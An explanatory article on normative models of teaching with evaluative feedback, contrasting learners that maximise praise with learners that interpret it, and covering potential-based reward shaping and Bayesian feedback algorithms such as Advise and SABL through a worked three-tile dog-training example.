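# Normative models of teaching and learning with evaluative feedback

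## What evaluative feedback is and what a model of it must specify

Evaluative feedback is the reward, punishment, praise, criticism or silence with which a teacher responds to something a learner has just done, to try to change what the learner does later. Examples include a parent scolding a child, an owner giving a dog a biscuit, and a person training a robot by pressing buttons marked good and bad. A normative model of evaluative feedback is a mathematical account of how a teacher should choose these responses, given how the learner will interpret them, and how the learner should interpret them, given how the teacher chose them. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from this mutual dependence.

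*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) restricts evaluative feedback to rewarding or aversive experiences that one social agent causes in another, in a manner ultimately designed to bring about learning. A bee sting is not evaluative feedback because no one is teaching. Laughter at a schoolboy who passes wind usually isn't either. His friends are the ones laughing, and he may enjoy it, but they are rarely trying to train him.

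Evaluative feedback differs from other ways of teaching in that the learner acts first and the teacher can only comment afterwards. A demonstration needs no attempt from the learner, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) accordingly treats it as a sample of the expert's own behaviour, independent of anything the learner has tried. Instruction names an action before the learner takes it. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) similarly distinguish guidance about future actions from feedback about past ones. A teacher who gives examples, such as pointing out three spaniels to convey the word "spaniel", also chooses the material, whereas a teacher who can only evaluate must work with whatever the learner does.

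Corrective feedback, like evaluative feedback, follows an attempt, but it supplies the right answer. A bare "no" indicates only that the attempt was wrong. If the learner had two options, that identifies the right one, but if it had twenty, nineteen remain. Praise can also leave the best answer unknown, because "good" need not mean "best". How much a learner can infer from either word depends on what it assumes about the person who said it.

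### What "normative" means here

*Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) draws the usual distinction between descriptive theory, which concerns the choices people are disposed to make, and normative theory, which concerns the choices they ought to be disposed to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that, in the orthodox theory, an agent ought to prefer the option with the greatest expected value, judged by the agent's own desires and beliefs, whether or not those desires are appropriate or those beliefs reasonable. So if an owner wants a dog indoors, a normative model of dog training can be used to calculate which feedback would get it there. The calculation doesn't cover whether the dog should be indoors, or whether an electric shock is an acceptable way to get it there, unless someone adds those considerations to the model.

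So evidence that people teach badly does not refute a normative model of teaching. But facts about people still matter, because a learner's best interpretation of praise depends on when its teacher actually gives it. A model of the ideal learner therefore needs to include a reasonably accurate description of the teacher.

### The three-tile path and the basic vocabulary

Suppose a path of three tiles leads to a house, with tile 3 next to the door. A dog stands on one of the tiles, and its owner wants it to go into the house. The dog can step forward or back on every tile, but a fence behind tile 1 blocks the step back, so a dog that tries it stays on tile 1. Entering the house ends the walk. The owner can only reward or punish the dog, and cannot lead it, point, or show it the way. This example simplifies a task from *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*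 (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), in which participants taught a virtual dog to take a four-step route through a yard of nine tiles and avoid a garden.

The vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn what to do from reward. A state is the agent's situation, here the tile the dog is on. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The target policy is the one the teacher wants the learner to follow, here "forward" on all three tiles. With two actions on each of three tiles, there are eight policies without randomness, so a dog that knows only that its owner wants one of them starts with eight hypotheses.

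A reward is a number that scores a single step. Value looks further ahead: the value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes the action and then carries on under some given policy. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward by that factor for every step of delay. If R is the reward for a step, s the present state, s′ the state the step leads to, and V(s′) the value of being there, then the value of action a is

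Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(s′),

and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose. Let the owner attach a reward of 1 to the dog's entering the house and 0 to every other step, and let γ be 0.9. For a dog that walks straight in, stepping forward is worth 1 on tile 3, 0.9 on tile 2 and 0.81 on tile 1.

These numbers depend on one another. If stepping forward from tile 2 earns no immediate reward but is worth 0.9, then being on tile 3 has to be worth 1. The values of connected actions always constrain one another in this way, but rewards need not. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a high value on opening a jar of honey but a low value on reaching into it. These values are incoherent if there is no other way to get the honey out. In contrast, someone with lactose intolerance who loves mint ice cream and feels sick afterwards gets a positive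 reward and then a negative one, which is unlucky but not contradictory. This difference matters for feedback because a comment on the value of one step also bears on the steps around it, while a reward for one step implies nothing about the next. This is one reason to interpret feedback instead of collecting it.

The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state under the learner's current policy, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better the action is than what the learner would achieve on average from the same state, so it changes as the learner improves. The table gives the figures for two dogs, one that steps forward or back with equal probability and one that already walks straight to the house.

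| Step | Value, if the dog then walks straight in | Advantage for the random dog | Advantage for the trained dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile 1, forward | 0.81 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Tile 1, back | 0.73 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Tile 2, forward | 0.90 | +0.14 | 0 |
| Tile 2, back | 0.73 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| Tile 3, forward | 1.00 | +0.26 | 0 |
| Tile 3, back | 0.81 | −0.26 | −0.19 |

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed the advantage as a model of human trainers' feedback, which is positive while the learner is improving and fades to zero once it has the skill. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to any training signal that scores a learner relative to its current competence. Such a signal is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

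Bayes' rule, another tool that recurs throughout the subject, gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if the dog thinks the owner is equally likely to want "forward" or "back" on tile 2, and thinks praise is four times as likely after the right action as after the wrong one, one word of praise for stepping forward raises the probability of "forward" from 0.5 to 0.8.

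Softmax choice is a way of modelling an agent that usually, but not always, picks what it rates highest. The probability of action a is

exp(βQ(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β is the rationality parameter. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. On tile 2, with the values in the table, a dog with β = 1 steps forward 54 per cent of the time, and a dog with β = 10 does so 85 per cent of the time.

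### How the teacher and the learner interact

Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe the interaction as a modified Markov game, a game in which the players' actions change a shared state. At each step, the learner takes an action, the teacher responds with a number f between −1 and 1, and the world moves to a new state. Negative numbers are punishments, positive numbers are rewards, and the size of the number is the strength of the feedback. For example, praise might be 0.5 and an electric shock −1. The history is the record of states, actions and feedback so far.

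Say the dog begins on tile 2 and steps back, and the owner scolds it (−0.5). From tile 1 it steps forward and hears praise (+0.5), then steps forward again from tile 2 and hears praise again. The history now has three entries:

(tile 2, back, −0.5), (tile 1, forward, +0.5), (tile 2, forward, +0.5).

A learning strategy maps each history to a policy, which specifies what the learner will do on every tile. Two kinds of learner can derive different policies from the same three-entry history. A reward-maximising learner treats the feedback numbers as rewards and works out which steps will yield the largest total. An interpreting learner treats them as evidence about what the teacher wants or knows, and updates its belief in each of the eight possible target policies.

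A feedback rule assigns a number to every action the learner might take in every state. A teaching strategy is a function from histories to feedback rules, so the teacher can change rules depending on what has happened so far. For example, "praise forward steps and scold backward ones" is a single feedback rule, which a dog owner could use indefinitely. An owner who starts with that rule but stops praising a step once the dog has taken it correctly five times is changing rules within one strategy.

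How good a teaching strategy is depends on the learning strategy it is paired with. Together they produce a sequence of policies, which describe the learner's behaviour after each step. Ho, Cushman and colleagues assume that the teacher prefers sequences in which more of the target policy appears earlier. For simplicity, they also assume that the world's response to an action and the policy the learner arrives at are both deterministic, though they regard adding randomness as straightforward.

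### Four things to fix

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies human feedback along nine dimensions, and its formal scheme lets feedback depend even on how tired the teacher is. A normative model can be simpler, but it must specify what the teacher knows, which signals are available, how the teacher chooses among them, and what the learner assumes about that choice.

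Teachers in these models nearly always know the target policy. To give feedback that follows the advantage, they must also know what the learner currently tends to do. Strictly, computing an advantage would require looking inside the learner, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that in practice trainers estimate its policy by watching the learner behave.

Their experiment shows that people use such estimates. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Each worker learned at the outset that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw it behave accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same "alright" route, which was safe but not the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of that round an average of 9.8 if they had been watching a bad dog, −18.3 if they had been watching an alright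 one and −10.8 if they had been watching a good one. A model in which feedback depends only on the action and the target policy cannot produce that change of sign.

The fit with the advantage is looser. The alright dog's step was its usual behaviour, so the advantage was zero, yet the dog received clear disapproval, at least as much as the good dog received for getting worse. The result is better evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour than that it follows this formula.

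Najar and Chetouani list systems that accept as feedback any number from −1 to 1, only the two extremes, only praise, or the labels "correct" and "wrong". People may use fewer signals than a system allows. Ho, Cushman and colleagues gave participants a continuous slider with five labelled points, running from a shock to a few treats, and in their first experiment 79 per cent of responses fell on or very near a label. A model must also count silence as a possible signal. Silence means "wrong" if an owner praises every correct step and never scolds, but it carries no information if the owner is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong steps.

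A model must also specify the teacher's rule for choosing signals, because the teacher's knowledge and the available signals do not determine that choice. Metz and colleagues describe an earlier formalism that treats every kind of feedback, from demonstrations to direct rewards, as a choice from a set of options. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) studies a single learning algorithm under three rules for making this choice, in which the trainer's number represents a reward, a judgment of the policy, or an advantage. When the random dog on the path steps forward from tile 2, an owner who reports reward gives 0, because the dog is not in the house yet. An owner who reports agreement with the target policy gives 1. One who reports the advantage gives 0.14, and will give 0 for the same step once the dog is trained.

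All three owners are literal teachers, who give accurate feedback without considering what the learner will infer from it. A pedagogic teacher chooses feedback that will lead the learner to the right conclusion, and so may lavishly praise a small step that the dog would otherwise misunderstand.

The learner sees the numbers but not the rule that produced them, so it needs its own feedback model, which is an assumption about how probable each signal is, given its action and what the teacher wants. A literal learner assumes a literal teacher, and a pragmatic learner assumes a pedagogic one, which leads to a regress of each party reasoning about the other. The learner's assumption may be false. Teachers can also be wrong about learners. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) describes earlier findings that people who train reward-maximising machines seem to act as though the machine were responding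 to what they meant.

A mismatch between how the teacher gives feedback and how the learner interprets it can undo a lesson that was going well. Suppose the owner reports the advantage, but the dog assumes that every correct step earns praise. At first, forward steps do earn praise. Once the dog masters the path, the praise stops, and the dog, reasoning correctly from its false assumption, begins to doubt that forward was right.

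## Deciding whether to maximise feedback or interpret it

Anyone who models a learner must decide how it responds to praise, and the traditional assumption is that it tries to get more. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists applied principles from experiments with food and shocks on animals to raising children, assuming that a scolding works much like the prick of a thorn. This approach later lost its supporters. Computer scientists made the same assumption about machines, and found that the machines often forgot what people had taught them or picked up habits their trainers didn't notice. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues blame the assumption for both failures, and argue that a teacher's feedback works best when the learner treats it as information about which actions are good.

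### Two distinctions and the learners they produce

The argument starts from the difference between reward and value. Without a teacher, an animal's rewards are fixed but its values change. Honey tastes good from birth, but the animal has to learn where to find it, and learn again when the honey moves. A teacher complicates this in two ways.

One complication is how the learner classifies the feedback. It may experience praise as a reward in itself and look for ways to get more, which Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues call reward feedback. Or it may take praise as a comment on the value of what it has just done, which they call value feedback. The other complication is what the learner changes in response. It may revise only its estimates of where actions lead (value update), or it may change what it finds rewarding (reward update).

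Three of the four possible combinations matter to the argument. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she treats the praise as a reward and updates her values, she shares to be praised, which makes her what the previous section called a reward-maximising learner. If she treats the praise as a comment on value, she may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships, even though she can't yet see how. Or she may infer that her father considers sharing good in itself, and come to enjoy it for its own sake. In the last two cases she is an interpreting learner.

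An animal on its own has no higher standard for changing what it likes, and if it could do so freely, it might stop enjoying the things that keep it alive. Other people supply such a standard. For example, a child who notices that the healthiest adults around her enjoy avocados has some reason to acquire the taste. She may also find that others trust her more if she truly likes sharing than if she shares for gain.

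### How a reward-maximising dog exploits praise

The three-tile path shows what can go wrong when a learner maximises feedback. Suppose the owner gives 1 for every forward step, including the one into the house, and −0.5 for every backward step. The dog cares only about this feedback and has a discount factor of 0.9.

From tile 1, a dog that walks straight into the house collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it instead steps forward to tile 2 and back to tile 1 forever, each lap is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A lap takes two steps, so each one counts for 0.81 as much as the one before, and the total is 0.55 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 2.89. This is more than the dog collects by going in, so it never enters the house. It can do even better by walking to tile 3 and then pacing between tiles 3 and 2, which is worth about 3.61.

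This is a positive reward cycle, which the owner can break by scolding harder. The incentive to turn back is strongest on tile 3, because going in ends the praise. Entering from there earns 1. If each backward step carries a penalty of p, pacing forever from tile 3 is worth (0.9 − p) ÷ 0.19, which is less than 1 only when p exceeds 0.71.

Considering a single detour gives the same answer. Stepping back incurs a penalty of p, and stepping forward again earns 0.9 after discounting. The detour also delays the final reward by two steps, which reduces its value from 1 to 0.81. The dog therefore gains 0.9 and loses p + 0.19, so the detour is worthwhile if p is less than 0.71. With a penalty of 0.6, pacing at the start of the path would be worse than finishing, but a dog that reached tile 3 would still turn round at the door.

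The required penalty depends on the dog's patience. For a discount factor γ, it is γ + γ² − 1, which is 0.97 when γ is 0.99 but only 0.44 when γ is 0.8. An impatient dog would therefore walk in under the owner's original scheme. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people could train only those reward-maximising machines that ignored long-term reward. Such machines avoid cycles but don't plan ahead.

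Ho, Cushman and colleagues prove that a fixed feedback rule cannot teach a target policy to a reward-maximising learner if the rule contains a cycle worth more to the learner than following that policy. This holds even with a better learning algorithm, because such a learner ends up with whichever policy is worth most from every state. If a cycle is worth more than the target policy from even one state, the target is not that policy.

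The owner could instead reward only the step into the house, so the dog could collect no rewards on the way. But a dog that steps at random from tile 1 would take 12 steps on average to earn its first reward, or 110 steps on a ten-tile path.

People tend to leave the cycles in place. In the first of the 2019 experiments, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that contained at least one cycle, and in later experiments people kept rewarding intermediate steps even when the virtual dog was exploiting those rewards.

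### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task in order to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known failures of shaping, in which the learner pursues the extra rewards at the expense of the task, come from extra rewards that lack a particular form. To give them that form, the teacher assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and rewards each step by the change in potential:

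F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the dog gains reward as it moves to states with higher potential and loses the same amount as it returns to where it started, so a full lap gives it no net reward. The formula includes a small correction for discounting.

On the path, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the house, so it is −3, −2 and −1 on the three tiles and 0 in the house. The table compares the resulting feedback with the owner's original scheme.

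| Step | Original feedback | Potential-based feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Tile 1, forward | +1 | +1.2 |
| Tile 1, back (into the fence) | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Tile 2, forward | +1 | +1.1 |
| Tile 2, back | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Tile 3, forward | +1 | +1.0 |
| Tile 3, back | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Under the new scheme, a dog that walks straight in from tile 1 collects 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. A dog that paces forever between tiles 1 and 2 also collects 3, and so does one that keeps bumping into the fence forever. The formula adds each tile's potential when the dog arrives and subtracts it when the dog leaves, so all the potentials cancel except the starting tile's. Since the extra feedback adds the same amount to every course of action, it can't change which one is best.

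This feedback also gives a dog that cares about nothing else no reason to prefer going into the house to pacing. For the dog to prefer going in, it needs some further reward, such as a biscuit worth 1 inside the door. From tile 1 the biscuit is worth 0.81, so going in is worth 3.81 in total, while pacing is still worth 3.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the condition is necessary. Any other change to the rewards, except rescaling them all, may lead the learner to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

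To use this method, the owner must choose a potential for every tile, know the dog's discount factor, and respond correctly to every step, however dull. With the potentials above, this includes giving the dog 0.3 for walking into a fence, which few owners would think of doing. If the owner keeps praising but tires of scolding, the cycle returns. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that calculating suitable feedback in real time is extremely demanding for a person, though a computer program that covers the whole environment can do it.

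Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving these extra rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates include the potentials. Potential-based shaping is therefore an indirect way of giving the learner information about value. A learner that could interpret praise as a comment on value would get this information directly.

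### What an interpreting learner gains

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues claim three advantages for interpretation, besides freedom from reward cycles.

**A learner that interprets feedback can retain what it learned after the feedback stops.** A reward-maximising dog gradually loses interest once its owner falls silent, a process psychologists call extinction. Suppose the dog values a forward step at 1 and, after each step, moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the feedback it received. After ten steps without praise, the estimate is down to 0.11. An interpreting dog treats praise as evidence that going forward is right but does not treat silence as evidence that it is wrong, so its estimate does not change. The estimate may still decline eventually if the dog never discovers what makes going forward worthwhile. A learner that has adopted the teacher's reward, like the daughter who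 now enjoys sharing, doesn't need to make that discovery.

This advantage depends on a feedback model in which silence carries no information, like the one Ho, Cushman and colleagues gave their interpreting learner. The dog at the end of the previous section also interpreted feedback, but it expected praise for every correct step, so it lost what it had learned when the praise stopped.

Children's behaviour often outlasts the rewards for it. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues cite a study in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, these children were still eating more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. In another study, adults praised or scolded boys aged 8 to 11 for giving away their winnings, and the boys still behaved accordingly two weeks later. Simple extinction doesn't easily explain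 these results, but they don't establish that the children had interpreted the feedback. The rewarded children may have eaten more of the vegetable during the training and got used to the taste.

**One signal can inform the learner about a whole plan.** A toddler climbs onto a chair to reach a shiny object on the kitchen counter, which his mother knows is a butcher's knife. She scolds him. If he treats the scolding as a reward of −1 for climbing on the chair, the knife remains just as attractive, and next time he will use a stool if doing so carries no penalty. If he treats it as a comment on the value of climbing, he can consider what his mother thought it would lead to. Climbing on the chair, reaching the counter and grabbing the knife are steps in one plan, and their values depend on one another, so her disapproval of the climbing is also evidence against grabbing the knife.

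The dog can reason forwards in the same way. Suppose it learns that its owner values a forward step from tile 1 at 0.81, and it knows that moving between tiles brings no reward. Then tile 2 must be worth 0.81 ÷ 0.9 = 0.9. That value can only come from moving to tile 3, which must be worth 1, so a reward of 1 must lie just beyond it. The dog has used one number to work out the value of two steps it has never taken. Real praise is far less precise than 0.81, but it supports the same kind of inference.

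Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the toddler does more than associate the scolding with whatever is near the chair, since the refrigerator is always near the chair too and he doesn't learn to avoid it. Their account explains why the lesson spreads to some objects and not others. It also allows for misunderstanding, since his mother may have scolded him only because she was afraid he would fall.

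**A learner can use one signal to learn about actions it has not taken.** If a teacher rewards only the best of 26 possible actions, A to Z, a learner praised for trying A knows that none of the other 25 is better. A reward-maximising learner can't draw that conclusion, because even if A gives a reward of 1, B might give 2.

The inference works only if the teacher had the alternatives in mind when choosing the feedback, and some teachers don't. In the first of the 2019 experiments, 16 of the 39 participants were in a group that broadly rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. Their praise meant something like "you may walk here", so a learner that took it to mean "this is the best step" would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

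### When maximising is the better choice

Reward maximisation can still be a good strategy, because it requires no theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. A learner can use the same process to learn from an owner's biscuits, a vending machine and the weather, without working out which of them is trying to teach it.

Rewards can also speed up learning about rare harms. Suppose a hive is usually empty, but one visit in ten ends in stings worth −10, so the average visit is worth −1. A learner relying on its own experience has a 35 per cent chance of making ten visits without being stung, and could easily conclude that the hive is safe. If a teacher gives a scolding worth −1 at the empty hive, the learner has the right estimate after a single visit. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues describe this as smoothing over the natural rewards, and grant that it works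 even when the learner only maximises. The teacher does have to stop at some point, because scolding the learner after every safe visit, on top of the occasional stings, would eventually make the hive look almost twice as bad as it is.

Maximising feedback also works well when the teacher is consistent. Ho, Cushman and colleagues simulated a teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the goal by the path and a moderate punishment for walking backwards or entering the garden. This teacher eventually taught the task to all six learning algorithms they tried, four of which maximised feedback and two of which interpreted it. A simulated teacher that rewarded every correct step succeeded mainly with the two that interpreted feedback. So a teacher who doesn't know whether a learner maximises or interprets feedback may do better with well-designed incentives, as long as the teacher can apply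 them consistently.

Teachers use reward and punishment for their own benefit as well as the learner's, so the choice also depends on whose interests the lesson serves. A learner that maximises feedback stops cooperating when the feedback stops, whereas one that has adopted its teacher's rewards keeps serving the teacher's ends, good or bad. Adopting a teacher's rewards is therefore only as safe as the choice of teacher, and Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that learners might be inclined to trust particular people, such as their parents.

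### What interpretation requires

A learner that interprets feedback must first recognise when someone is trying to communicate. Adults and children respond to cues such as eye contact or their own name. For example, when a demonstrator signals that they intend to teach, children copy the action more closely and explore less.

The learner must also infer values it can't observe. In one of the studies that Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues review, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, and then did what the adult had been trying to do, though they had never seen anyone succeed. In another, a demonstrator turned on a light with her head. Children copied this a week later only if her hands had been free, as though they had inferred that she had a reason for not using them.

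Such reasoning can lead to error. Children also copy plainly useless steps, even after an experimenter has told them not to. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues take this as a sign that the children think those steps have some hidden value, which would mean they are over-interpreting what they were shown.

Finally, the learner must be able to adopt the values it infers. Many people come to like the burn of chilli peppers, but experimenters have found it extremely difficult to condition rats to like it. Four- and five-year-olds will put their toys away even when their mother is out of the room. Children seem to adopt such rules more readily when feedback is mild and sparse than when a task needs constant reward and punishment, as one would expect if they were interpreting the feedback. But this is only a correlation, and children who are easy to teach may need less punishment.

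Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues describe the evidence for all three abilities as circumstantial. Most of it concerns imitation and demonstration, and researchers had rarely tested the abilities with evaluative feedback.

### Why other animals seldom teach this way

If feedback works well only for learners with these abilities, species that lack them should seldom use it to teach. Biologists had instead expected animals to punish cheats and coach their young, because animals learn readily from reward and punishment.

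The evidence for coaching is sparse. A field researcher saw a high-ranking baboon eat poisoned fruit and then threaten younger animals that tried to eat it, but this is a single anecdote. Macaque mothers pucker their lips at their infants to encourage them to walk, but encouraged infants walked significantly more than the others in only one of twelve weeks of observation. Hens peck and scratch more when they see their chicks eating harmful food, though they may just be drawing attention to something better. Pied babblers make a purring call while feeding their nestlings and later use it to lead them to new food, so the call is a lure rather than a response to the nestlings' behaviour.

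In the closest case, a female cowbird answers some of a male's songs with a stroke of her wing, and he then sings those songs more often. Her wing stroke is feedback on an action, but it is part of courtship and doesn't pass on a general skill. Meerkats teach their pups by giving them dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, but they don't use reward or punishment.

All this fits the prediction, but it is a weak test. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that coaching may be hard to detect in the wild. They were also explaining a pattern biologists had already noticed, which supports a theory less than predicting a new one would. And coaching could be rare because learners can't interpret feedback or because adults can't plan it, and we can't tell which from its rarity alone. One comparison does bear on the learners, though it tested imitation rather than learning from feedback. When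 children and chimpanzees watched someone fail at a task, the children copied the attempted action, while the chimpanzees mostly tried to recreate results.

Dogs make it hard to draw a sharp line between humans and other animals. Ho, Cushman and colleagues cite findings that dogs, unlike wolves, are sensitive to human signals of communicative intent such as eye contact. The dog on the path may therefore have at least some of what it needs to interpret its owner.

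### Evidence and qualifications since 2017

Later work has mostly supported the communicative view, though much of it concerns the people who give feedback. In *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, which Ho and Cushman co-wrote, people expected a punishment that carried a message but left the offender's payoffs unchanged to work as well as one that reduced them. In some situations they preferred the punishment that left payoffs unchanged, which would make no sense if punishment were only an incentive. However, people's expectations about what works may be wrong. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* describes an experiment in which teachers guided naive learners using only evaluative feedback, and again tended to structure it communicatively.

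Some of the most direct evidence about learners comes from older studies of what psychologists call the praise and criticism paradox, which Ho, Cushman and colleagues discuss. Participants took praise well and criticism badly when they believed that the teacher did not know how able they were. The pattern reversed when they believed that the teacher did know. The teacher's knowledge would not matter to a learner that only tried to maximise praise.

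Ho, Cushman and colleagues make the most important qualification themselves. If rewards and punishments were arbitrary signals, people could use a shock to mean "correct" as easily as a biscuit, but hardly anyone would. Biscuits probably mean "correct" because dogs like biscuits. Interpreting feedback may therefore depend on the same reactions that drive a reward-maximising learner, and the researchers expect people to mix incentives and signals in many settings. They also leave open whether children learn to exploit the reward cycles their parents create, as the virtual dogs did.

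## Inverting a fixed model of the teacher

An interpreting learner has to infer what the teacher wants from what the teacher did. The simplest way is to assume a fixed feedback model and apply Bayes' rule. A literal learner does this, without considering that the teacher may have anticipated the learner's reasoning.

### From feedback to a belief about the target policy

Ho, Cushman and colleagues call their version an action-signalling learner. It starts with a prior probability for every possible target policy π*. After a history h of states s, actions a and feedback f, its belief in each policy is

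P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

where ∝ means that the learner rescales the results to sum to one. To decide what to do in a given state, it adds up the probabilities of all the policies that prescribe each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

The feedback model supplies the factors in the product. In this one, all that matters is whether the action matches the target policy:

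P(f | right action) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−kf))

P(f | wrong action) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(kf))

The number k sets how sharply the learner expects feedback to separate right actions from wrong ones, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues set it to 2. Praise worth 0.5 then scores 0.73 if the action was right and 0.27 if it was wrong. A biscuit worth 1 scores 0.88 and 0.12. Silence (f = 0) scores 0.5 either way, so it doesn't change the learner's beliefs.

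In the history from the first section, the dog stepped back from tile 2 and was scolded, then stepped forward from tile 1 and from tile 2 and was praised each time. With only two actions, scolding "back" gives the same evidence as praising "forward", so the dog has two pieces of evidence about tile 2 and one about tile 1. If it began with all eight policies equally likely, it now believes with probability 0.88 that forward is right on tile 2 and with probability 0.73 that it is right on tile 1. It has no evidence about tile 3, so its belief there is still 0.5. The probability of the policy "forward everywhere" has risen from 0.125 to 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.32, the same as that of "forward, forward, back".

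People find such a learner easy to teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 180 participants, who trained a virtual learner over ten "game days" of at most ten steps. Each participant's learner used one of the six algorithms simulated in the previous section. The learner was a dog in two experiments and a four-year-old boy in the third, and in one of the dog experiments it never tried random steps. In all three experiments, participants taught every kind of learner to keep to the path, but had much more success getting the action-signalling learners to finish the route.

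### Advise and the accuracy of the teacher

An earlier algorithm reached almost the same update by asking how far a learner should trust a label. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced Advise, which accepts only the labels "right" and "wrong" and assumes that each label is accurate with probability C. Suppose an action has collected some approvals and some disapprovals. If the action is right, every approval has probability C and every disapproval 1 − C. If it is wrong, the two swap places. Most of the factors cancel, and from a starting belief of 0.5, the probability that the action is right is

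C^d ÷ (C^d + (1 − C)^d),

where d is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals. With C = 0.8 and d = 2, this is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Five approvals and three disapprovals give the same answer as two approvals and none. If C is 0.5, the labels are noise and the belief never moves.

This formula evaluates each action separately, so it allows several actions in one state to be right. If the learner knows that only one action is right, evidence for any action is also evidence against the others, and the probability of each becomes proportional to (C ÷ (1 − C))^d. With four actions and C = 0.8, two approvals for one action raise its probability from 0.25 to 0.84. One disapproval lowers it from 0.25 to 0.08 and raises the probability of each of the other three only to 0.31.

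The action-signalling learner applies the same rule as Advise, but with an accuracy that depends on the strength of the feedback. It scores praise at 0.73 and a biscuit at 0.88, and Advise would need these values of C to draw the same conclusions.

Griffith and colleagues designed Advise for a learner that also receives rewards from its environment. The learner uses those rewards to estimate how likely each action is to be best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones inferred from the teacher's feedback, then rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if the dog's own experience gives forward a probability of 0.3 and its owner's labels give it 0.94, the combined probability is 0.87. Multiplying is correct if the two sources are independent given which action is best.

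They tested the algorithm, Advise, on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, against three methods that turn labels into numerical rewards. On a scale where 0 is the score of a learner without feedback, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man when the labels were always present and always correct, and the best of the other methods scored 0.58. In Frogger the figures were 0.45 and 0.16. Advise had the best score in six of the eight combinations of game and label quality. But the teacher was a computer program, and the researchers told Advise its error rate, so the tests could not show whether people fit the model.

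Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched recordings of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The learner then practised for 1,000 games with this fixed set of labels, assuming each label had a 0.7 probability of being correct. It averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another, compared with 444 and 372 with a simulated teacher and 426 and 354 with no teacher.

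The volunteers did better because they approved of any move that might win, while the simulated teacher marked every departure from its one winning strategy as wrong. So a teacher who knows one perfect policy can be less helpful than one who recognises several good ones.

### What silence means

Those volunteers gave no response to about 30 per cent of the moves. Neither Advise nor the action-signalling learner uses these silences. Whether this wastes information depends on how the teacher tends to use silence.

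Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built those habits into the feedback model. Their algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), assumes that the teacher first judges whether the action was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε. The teacher then praises an action judged right and scolds one judged wrong, except that they stay silent with probability μ₊ in the first case and μ₋ in the second.

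The table shows how a dog should interpret each response from an owner who seldom praises but nearly always scolds (ε = 0.1, μ₊ = 0.7 and μ₋ = 0.1), assuming the dog knows these rates.

| Response | Probability if the action was right | Probability if it was wrong | Belief that it was right, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Scolding | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.10 |
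| Silence | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64 | 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16 | 0.80 |

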